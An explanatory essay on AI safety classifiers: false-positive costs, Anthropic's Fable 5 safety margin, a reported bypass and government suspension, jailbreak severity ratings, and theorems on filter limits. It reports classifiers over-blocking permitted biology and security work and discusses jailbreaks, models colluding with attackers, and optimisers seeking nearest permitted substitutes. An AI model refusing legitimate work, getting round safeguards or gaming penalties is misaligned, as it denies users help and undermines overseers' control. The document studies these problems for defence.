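Anthropic has since used a similar method commercially. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company collected harmful exchanges about cybersecurity, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. Its classifiers also have to cover long coding tasks, where ordinary work and attacks can look alike, so it is harder to avoid flagging harmless requests than it was in the 2024 experiment.

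### Counting the false alarms

A patch that adds very few false positives per thousand requests can still inconvenience many people. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. The table compares two rates of flagging harmless traffic. The last row assumes that a reviewer spends one minute on each flag and works eight hours a day.

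| Share of harmless traffic flagged | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms per day** | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| **Harmful exchanges caught** | 95 | 95 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| **False alarms for each harmful exchange caught** | 400 | 53 |
| **Reviewers needed to check every flag** | 79 | 11 |

At the lower rate, the classifier flags 33,000 fewer harmless exchanges a day without letting any more harm through. Even so, if a developer suspended users after one flag, almost all of those suspended would be innocent.

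These averages don't show how many false alarms the last few catches add. Suppose the developer starts at the lower rate and moves the threshold so that the classifier catches 98 harmful exchanges instead of 95, while the share of harmless traffic flagged rises to 0.38%. Each additional catch then adds 11,000 false alarms. Few people would accept that to stop three insults. If the three exchanges could help someone attack a power grid, the developer might accept it, although the benefit is smaller if the attacker can try again.

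A person who sends 50 messages a day has about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm each day at the higher rate, compared with 2.5% at the lower rate. False alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect, although this calculation spreads them evenly over all users. Someone who studies viruses may get a false alarm in every conversation.

### Fable 5's safety margin

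Anthropic accepted a high rate of false positives from its classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not want to wait until the classifiers could better separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. For biology, it later estimated that waiting would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

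Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which professional testers also do with permission.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other widely available models or tools can already find.
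- Benign uses, such as debugging, installing security updates and studying for a certificate.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block all prohibited or high-risk requests. They also blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. These made up the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

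A safety margin compensates for ordinary classifier errors, and it can also limit what a jailbreak achieves. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the classifier's score for any request by 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, a harmful request that normally scores 0.95 would drop to 0.45 and get through. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier would still block it. A milder request that normally scores 0.7 would drop to 0.2 and get through, so the jailbreak would only reach material that was probably harmless anyway.

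At first, the weaker model that answered blocked requests was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched to it automatically and told the user, but developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they caught would be harmless. Security researchers soon complained about them. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, was quoted by SC Media as saying that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, reported that just asking for secure code triggered the safeguards.

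Outside testers found very different rates depending on what they asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from two evaluation companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. An unnamed tester published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small experiment with multiple-choice exam questions.

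| Who measured | What they measured | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | User sessions, on average | Under 5% |
| **Artificial Analysis** | Tasks from a set of ten general tests | About 8% |
| **Agents' Last Exam** | Long computer tasks | About 35% |
| **Unnamed tester** | 120 exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| **Vals AI** | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

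These figures are consistent because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or security. The average can therefore be below 5% even if a few professions are almost completely blocked, and it is nearly meaningless for people in those professions.

The false positives in the exam experiment were concentrated in biology, chemistry and medicine. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, along with 11 of 15 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

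The experiment was too small and narrow to give a general rate. The tester used only the first 15 questions in each subject, through one program and at one time, and Anthropic can change its classifiers at any time. The overall figure of 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, since half of them were close to biology or chemistry. The experiment also does not establish that Fable 5 blocked school biology more readily than virology. If the true rates were the same, a gap of four questions or more would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

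How much a diverted user loses depends on how capable the weaker model is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when every block counted as a failure. Opus must have answered more than a third of all the questions correctly, so a user with the fallback switched on would barely have noticed the blocks. The loss may be larger on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the completion rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for tasks partly or wholly diverted to Opus, though some of that gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

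To investigate jailbreaks and false positives and prepare future patches, Anthropic also required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because it would have had to give Anthropic its secret questions.

### The bypass and the export controls

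On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Department of Commerce barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

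The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ sharply on how serious the bypass was. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, wrote that the report reportedly described a way to reach Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and that the White House was worried about China gaining access. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, that it had seen only a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, previously known flaws.

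Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. The first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and reported that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code.

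If that is right, the outputs in the Amazon report gave an attacker nothing new. The comparison is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the report contains only what the researchers asked for, and the same technique might have gotten more out of the model. Anthropic said the bypass did not expose any abilities unique to the model, but the company was defending its own product and made the comparison itself.

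Anthropic said the bypass reached only into the safety margin, where it unlocked routine defensive work. Code that demonstrates an exploit is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, but by September its rules allowed Fable 5.1 to write inputs that only show that a flaw exists.

Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the patch and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement carries some weight because CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which imposed the controls. But Anthropic reported the opinion in a single sentence, without test results, and safeguards that were strong overall could still have had one serious gap.

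Outside critics mostly argued about the order rather than these technical claims. Kahn quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it targeted Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought it would drive Chinese-born researchers out of American companies. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for advertising the danger of its models so often that the government believed it. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The order is therefore poor evidence either way about how dangerous the bypass was.

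Anthropic nevertheless patched it, working with the government to train a new classifier. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure resembles the better of the two results in the Rapid Response experiment, which was for attacks that use a known strategy. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of the technique, which would better indicate how long the patch might last. It acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

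The false positives after the patch hurt users less than the suspension before it. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks, which in effect blocked every harmless request. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model. That argument depends on the jailbreak being narrow, which was disputed.

### Removing some of the blocks

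After June, Anthropic turned to the false positives. It had initially blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. On 7 August, it announced the rewritten rules and retrained classifier, which cut diversions in biology by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, which set out permitted uses in detail. Fable 5 could now help users with symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

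Diversions can fall because a classifier produces fewer false positives or because it misses more harmful requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a false-negative rate alongside the 85% figure. The original block was so broad that most of the questions no longer diverted were probably harmless.

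The next change, in Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, concerned cybersecurity. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* also reported a 60% reduction and attributed the figure to Anthropic, so the two reports are not independent measurements.

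Some of the improvement came from a change of policy. Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code because defenders usually have access to it. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs because attackers more often have only the compiled version. A request that counted as unwanted in June could therefore be acceptable in September, even if the classifier was no more accurate.

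Fable 5.1's safeguards also blocked significantly fewer purely defensive sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. Anthropic tested this on a sample of security-related sessions with two earlier models, using a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. The result depends on how well the language model judged each session, since Anthropic did not check its judgments against human labels. In another of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5, which suggests that the company had not reduced false positives simply by weakening the guardrail.

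Anthropic kept the safety margin wide because the new model was also better at offensive work. As a model becomes more capable, each harmful request the classifier misses can do more damage, so the developer may need a wider margin around the same boundary. A more accurate classifier can then leave users no better off if the developer uses the improvement to be more cautious.

Google also blocked a whole category of images when its image generator went wrong. In February 2024, users found that its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of historical figures, including German soldiers of the Nazi era, with an implausible mix of ethnicities. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The attempt to correct one fault had thus created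 another, along with false positives. Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people and began to restore the feature about six months later, starting with paying users.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In June, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon bypass was a minor flaw or a national emergency. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with input from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

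Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
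- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential can score zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but never lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick patch was possible, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

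Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could find it, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would be a CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

This measure helps a developer decide which patch is most urgent, since blocking something attackers can get elsewhere achieves little. But ratings will tend to fall as models improve. Once several companies sell models that can find difficult flaws, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model will score low, even though attackers as a group have become more capable. Low scores may therefore not reassure a government worried about total risk.

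The scale alone would not have settled the dispute in June. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing that weaker models couldn't provide, so it would have been a CJS-0. An official who believed that the technique unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities would have scored it high for capability gain and probably for breadth too. But with the scale, both sides would at least have known to test the same technique on harder targets that the weaker models couldn't handle.

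A shared severity rating could also help a developer choose among patches. For a critical jailbreak already in use against banks or power grids, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. One such measure, lowering the classifier's threshold, needs no retraining, and tens of thousands of false alarms a day might be acceptable until a better classifier is ready. For a jailbreak rated CJS-0, the developer could wait and include the case in the next round of training, with enough harmless examples to protect ordinary users from false alarms. In June, programmers using Fable 5 got a stricter classifier without that wait, in response to a bypass that Anthropic itself considered minor.

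## Why guardrail improvement is mostly reactive

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier after outside researchers found a way past it. Email spam filters have improved this way for decades. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) calls this a reactive arms race. A spammer works out which words a filter blocks and changes the message, for instance by misspelling "cheap". The designer collects the new messages and retrains the filter on them, so the misspelling also counts as a sign of spam. The spammer then looks for another change.

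In a proactive arms race, the designer simulates attacks on a spam filter before releasing it. The designer writes down what an attacker would want, know and be able to change, works out the best attack under those assumptions, and measures how well the filter performs against it. The designer then corrects the filter and repeats the process. Biggio and colleagues recommend this approach because it should force real attackers to spend more time, skill and resources on each new attack, so the filter stays useful for longer. The approach delays the reactive arms race but doesn't end it, because the simulation leaves out anything the designer failed to anticipate.

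In 2006, spammers began sending their text as pictures, which text-only filters could not catch. Filter designers added signatures of known spam pictures and software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then added random noise to each picture, and researchers responded by training classifiers to recognise spam pictures by their visual features. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues consider the cause debatable. The classifiers may have helped, but the pictures also took more time to make and more bandwidth to send than plain text.

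Reacting can be a reasonable strategy. Biggio and colleagues mention abstract models in which a reactive defender does about as well as a proactive one. In these models, the defender updates its defence by a rule that keeps its regret low, meaning its total losses stay close to those of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. But regret compares total losses over many rounds, so low regret is little reassurance if one successful attack could be disastrous.

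### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains. Their filter gives every feature of a message, such as a word, a number that reflects how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the numbers and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The adversary can change features, but each change has a cost. It looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if

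*cost of the changes < gain from getting through*

Suppose a spam message scores 3 points above a filter's threshold. Rewording the offer would remove 2 points at a cost of 1, leaving out the link would remove 2 points at a cost of 3, and leaving out the product's name would remove 4 points at a cost of 8, because the message would then sell very little. The cheapest way past the filter is to reword the offer and leave out the link, which costs 4. If the designer lowers the threshold by 2 points, the cheapest way is to reword the offer and leave out the name, which costs 9. A spammer who gains 6 from a delivered message would attack the original filter and give up on the stricter one. The stricter filter would also block more legitimate mail.

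Dalvi and colleagues built a classifier that anticipates the adversary's best changes instead of only moving the threshold. It considers what spam would look like after those changes, so it can treat a message just below the threshold as suspicious. In their experiments, it could greatly outperform an ordinary spam filter. However, they assumed that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the adversary knows the original classifier. They conceded that such complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, though each side can often make a rough guess.

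The contest would settle if it reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in a simple version of the game, where each possible change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message, and in more general versions the calculation is usually intractable. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton also investigated whether such contests can reach an equilibrium, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to make updating a filter faster and cheaper, but they thought complete automation would never be possible.

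### An argument in four premises

The argument that guardrail developers will keep reacting to other people's discoveries has four premises:

1. The possible inputs far outnumber those a developer can test.
2. The defender commits to a guardrail first, and attackers can then probe it and adapt.
3. A patch protects better against known failures than against unknown ones.
4. A guardrail strict enough to cover every failure would block too much legitimate use.

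If all four are true, developers will release guardrails with undiscovered failures, other people will find some of those failures, and the developers will have to fix them afterwards.

The number of possible inputs is enormous. A 30-word request in which each word has one synonym can take about a billion forms. But a classifier can correctly judge inputs it has never seen, so most untested inputs are not failures.

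Attackers also have to spend effort searching. Suppose a guardrail has 1,000 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and the developer fixes 990 of them before release. An attacker who discovers weaknesses at random would have to find about 91, on average, to reach one that still works, whereas without the fixes the first would have worked. In practice, some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. This helps the developer if both sides look in the same places, since the easy ones will already be fixed, but it helps an attacker whose knowledge or background leads them to look where the developer never did.

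Attackers move second, so they can learn about a classifier before trying to evade it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a classifier perfectly, so they studied how an attacker could learn enough to defeat one. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, as Dalvi and colleagues' filter does. Biggio and colleagues found that attackers could reliably evade a classifier without knowing its exact parameters, and therefore advised designers not to rely on keeping the classifier secret.

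But a provider that monitors traffic can also detect the probing and suspend the attacker's account. Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts, the monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each one, and five flags lead to suspension. The attacker then has about a 97% chance of being suspended before finishing. An ordinary user who sends 200 harmless messages, each with a 0.05% chance of being flagged, has less than a one in ten million chance of being suspended. But a virologist whose 200 harmless messages each have a 5% chance of being flagged is as likely to be suspended as the attacker. Suspension also does little to stop someone who can easily open new accounts, and no provider monitors how people use a model they have downloaded.

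A patch that only matches known attacks covers unknown failures poorly. Biggio and colleagues describe how attackers defeated early security systems of this kind by slightly varying known attacks, which was one reason designers turned to machine learning. The Rapid Response experiment showed that a retrained classifier can generalise much further. But the altered attacks in that experiment still used strategies the classifier had learned about, so the results give little indication of how it would do against an entirely new strategy.

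A defender can catch entirely new attacks by learning what normal use looks like and flagging everything else. Network operators use this method, called anomaly detection, to look for intruders. According to Biggio and colleagues, accurate anomaly detectors often produce many false alarms, because harmless traffic can be unusual too. Chatbot users often ask unusual questions, so a guardrail that blocked everything unfamiliar would frustrate them.

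In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider an even stricter option, in which the provider approves every input and output in advance. This could keep out unexpected content, but the model would become little more than a large lookup table. Checking how its approved answers could be combined might also take an unreasonable amount of work.

A developer doesn't have to cover every failure, however, because many of them do little harm. Anthropic said this about the jailbreaks disclosed to it for Fable 5, though the US government evidently considered one of them more serious. A developer can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally writes an insult and concentrate on requests about weapons, where even a few failures are much harder to tolerate.

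The objections weaken the argument without defeating it. Outsiders will probably keep finding failures that developers missed, but the premises don't determine how many they will find, how quickly, or how serious the failures will be. Those depend on how well developers search before release, how far their patches generalise and how quickly they notice an attack.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

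Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that no guardrail can be complete. Glukhov and colleagues began with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Since chatbots can write programs, no filter can correctly decide, for every program they might write, whether it is harmful.

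This result assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real ones. They cite malware detection as evidence that judging programs is also difficult in practice. But a guardrail, like antivirus software, can be useful without being right every time.

Their other main theorem applies to outputs of limited length. It has three assumptions:

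- The model can apply any transformation of text that a user specifies to its own output.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know which one it is.
- The filter must block a transformed text whenever the original was harmful and the user can recover it.

Under these assumptions, the filter must either allow every output or block every output, because any innocent-looking text might be a transformed version of a harmful one.

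Real filters don't meet the last assumption. They block a text when it is likely enough to be harmful, and their designers accept some errors. The theorem also covers only filters that examine the output alone, not systems that examine the prompt and output together, as some of Anthropic's newer classifiers do. Glukhov and colleagues expect those systems to have other limitations, such as missing harm that comes only from combining several individually harmless outputs.

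Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, based their results on cryptography. They used time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working at once. One kind of puzzle asks for the remainder when a number *r*, squared *t* times in a row, is divided by *n*:

*r^(2ᵗ) mod n*

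The person who makes the puzzle chooses *n* as the product of two primes, and knowing those primes allows a shortcut. If *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77 (7 × 11), the exponent is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker can divide this by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, as the exponent instead, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times. Factoring 77 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find the primes when *n* is large enough, and the maker can set *t* high enough to occupy a solver for as long as required.

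Ball and colleagues' main theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, someone could build a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model could distinguish from the innocent ones. The model has enough time to solve a puzzle hidden in a harmful prompt, but the filter doesn't. The theorem also assumes that the filter must accept innocent prompts and that, once in use, it lacks full access to the model's architecture and parameters.

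Ball and colleagues describe this model's behaviour as contrived. They proved that such a model can exist, but this does not imply that the filters around any current chatbot must fail. In two further theorems, the model uses cryptographic keys to cooperate with the attacker, and even filters with much more computing time cannot detect the harmful prompts. For output filters, they proved that every model has a counterpart whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's. This is true even if the filter runs longer than the model, but they constructed both the counterpart and the standard of harm for the proof.

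Contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. Ball and colleagues give the example of a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which attackers stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case. However, their conclusion that external filters cannot make a model safe is broader than the theorems support. It is most convincing when the model is untrusted, for instance because someone may have deliberately planted behaviour in it. A developer filtering its own model can let the filter examine the model's internal activity, a case the theorems do not cover.

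### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) bases its argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful, consistent set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

 Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his proof in May 2026. He represents a guardrail as a checker *C*, which accepts a statement *T* only if it finds a valid proof *p* of it. His main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement *T* such that

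*C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p*

In other words, the checker can never verify that statement.

The unverifiable statement in the proof concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, while printing a random text of the same length needs a program about as long as the text. Suppose the checker could verify, for some forbidden prompt, that every program printing it is longer than a million bits. A program shorter than that could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify any statement of this kind, although infinitely many of them are true.

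Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would let nothing through, even though it couldn't verify the statements in the proof. The proof also defines the forbidden prompts as those the policy already blocks.

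Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This limit makes the number of prompts finite, so a table could in principle contain the right decision for each one. Nobody could build a table that large, and Vassilev notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt, but the obstacle here is the number of prompts rather than Gödel's theorem.

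His informal argument is more persuasive. Human language is ambiguous, and people can express the same intention in a practically unlimited number of ways, so a finite set of rules is likely to miss some of them. This is good reason to expect that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust, the conclusion NIST announced in June 2026, but it does not prove it mathematically.

### Proving that a program is safe

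*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes more limited claims about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain action. The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until it performs the action, but no amount of running can confirm that it never will.

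For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been neither proved nor disproved, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper who proved the program safe would also have proved the conjecture.

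Pérez-Acle proved that no set of rules with checkable evidence can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. Adding rules doesn't fix this, because any set that certifies only safe programs misses some safe program about as long as the rules. A gatekeeper who uses such a set and runs only certified programs can still keep out every unsafe one, but will also reject safe programs that lack a certificate. These rejections are false positives, like the probably harmless requests that a safety margin blocks.

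However, a gatekeeper may not need to certify every safe program. A checkable list is enough if it includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none it must refuse. With a time limit on each program, every case becomes decidable, although a checker that is always correct must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". He does not estimate the probability of harm or claim that deployed systems fail.

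### Why existence does not mean low cost

An attacker knows that some string of characters will open a password-protected account, but knowing this doesn't help them guess it. A random 12-character password made of letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take around 100 billion years.

The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker tries random prompts at one cent each. If one prompt in a million works, finding a working one costs about $10,000 on average. If one in a trillion works, it costs about $10 billion. A bypass exists in both cases, but only the cheaper one is a practical threat to most guardrails.

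Real attackers do not search at random, so the rarity of failures can give a false sense of security, as it would have with Redwood Research's injury classifier. A proof that failures exist doesn't show how much a skilled search helps, and Vassilev points out that his own proof gives attackers no method for finding failures. Ball and colleagues prove that harmful prompts can be easy to produce, but only for the models they construct.

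The stronger reason to doubt current guardrails is practical experience: adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences.

### When the optimiser is the model itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described a similar problem that can arise without an outside attacker. Suppose a system chooses whichever action scores highest on some measure, but that action turns out to be undesirable, so the developer adds a penalty for it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that the next-best action may be a very similar one that narrowly avoids the penalty.

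The fairy-tale generator shows how this could happen. Suppose the developer patches its classifier so that the ending with the matches, which had scored 0.999 because of its cheerful tone, scores zero. The generator also has a one-in-10,000 chance of writing an ending in which the dragon teaches the children to juggle burning torches, and the classifier gives that ending 0.998. The torches overtake the feast when the strength reaches

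*s = log 1,000 / log(0.998 / 0.95) ≈ 140*

Before the patch, the matches had overtaken the feast at a strength of 92. The patch therefore lets the developer optimise harder before the stories become dangerous. But it doesn't correct the classifier's bias towards a cheerful tone, so another patch for torches might still miss fireworks.

A problem that returns in this way after each correction is usually called *patch-resistant*. It may still be solvable, because a system with the right goals would in theory have no reason to look for the nearest permitted substitute, but nobody yet knows how to specify those goals completely. A short instruction such as "make people happy, but not in a bad way" leaves out many human preferences, and a set of labelled bad examples will probably leave some out too.

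*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the same difficulty for a system that maximises a reward. The banned behaviour probably earned a high reward, which is why the system pursued it, so similar behaviour is likely to earn a high reward too. A patch that corrected the reward would last longer than one that only banned the behaviour. In the fairy-tale example, the developer could give the classifier many cheerful but dangerous endings, labelled as unsafe, so that it stops treating cheerfulness as evidence of safety. A comment on the paper objects that people who patch today's chatbots know the systems well enough to write partly general patches.

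A human attacker has their own purpose, pays for each attempt, and may give up if the cost is too high. In training, by contrast, the developer pays for the search and can stop it at any time.

Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with advanced systems that choose their own plans from a very wide range of possibilities. Stopping a training run may not be enough for such systems, because they could keep searching for permitted substitutes while in use.

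### Can an imperfect guardrail be good enough?

Gary Marcus thinks guardrails on language models are inadequate in principle. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he repeats a warning he published with Katie Conrad in January 2024 that almost any guardrail has to avoid being either too restrictive or too permissive, and that none had done so effectively. He thinks this was still true in June 2026. In his view, "Next-token predictors simply aren't built for safety", and the problem lies with generative AI as a whole, not with Anthropic. He argues that society must either curtail language models until a better technology exists or live with the consequences.

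Ball and colleagues also doubt that filters around a model can be sufficient, but they propose a different remedy, arguing that judgement about harm has to be part of the model itself. Marcus would presumably reject this remedy for language models, since he considers the technology unsuitable from the start.

Vassilev agrees that no guardrail will stop every attack, but he thinks partial security is worth pursuing. He recommends that developers constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal, he told NIST, is to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This resembles the condition in Dalvi and colleagues' game under which the adversary gives up, when the cost of an attack exceeds its benefit.

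Anthropic has a similar aim. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It tries to ensure that jailbreaks either are narrow or require a lot of resources, and it monitors use so that it can quickly stop those that succeed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this standard, because a requirement for perfect guardrails would keep its models off the market.

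Both sides therefore agree that current guardrails are imperfect, but they disagree about whether developers can make attacks expensive enough to deter attackers. Suppose finding a jailbreak costs $50,000. A fraudster who could earn only $500 with it has no reason to look, but someone who could sell it to 200 fraudsters for $400 each would receive $80,000. If the developer patches the jailbreak after 50 sales, the seller receives only $20,000 and loses money. A quick patch can discourage the next search even though it comes after the attack, which is a good reason to keep improving guardrails reactively.

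This economic reasoning works best for attackers who want money and for harms that build up gradually, such as spam and fraud. It is much weaker for a government or terrorist group that would commit almost any resources to succeed once. Vassilev notes that finding unknown flaws in traditional software has often required the resources of a nation state. He thinks AI systems are harder to protect because they accept ordinary language as input. He offers no evidence that developers can reach the equilibrium he describes.

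Marcus gives no argument that attacks must always take little effort or money. His claim that no guardrail has worked effectively depends on what the guardrail is for, since one that fails to stop a determined expert may still stop most fraudsters. His case is strongest for abilities that could cause a catastrophe if a guardrail failed once. Developers can restrict those abilities without withdrawing language models altogether, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners.

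## Measuring progress by the attacker's effort

Since no current guardrail stops every attack, developers need to know how much work it takes to get past one. The easiest test is to run a few thousand stored attacks against the guardrail and report the percentage it blocks, but this percentage treats all failures alike. Suppose guardrails A and B each block 990 of 1,000 stored attacks. A's ten failures come from ten different jailbreaks that each worked on a single request, while B's all come from one jailbreak that works on any request. Both guardrails score 99%, but anyone who finds that one jailbreak can get every request past B.

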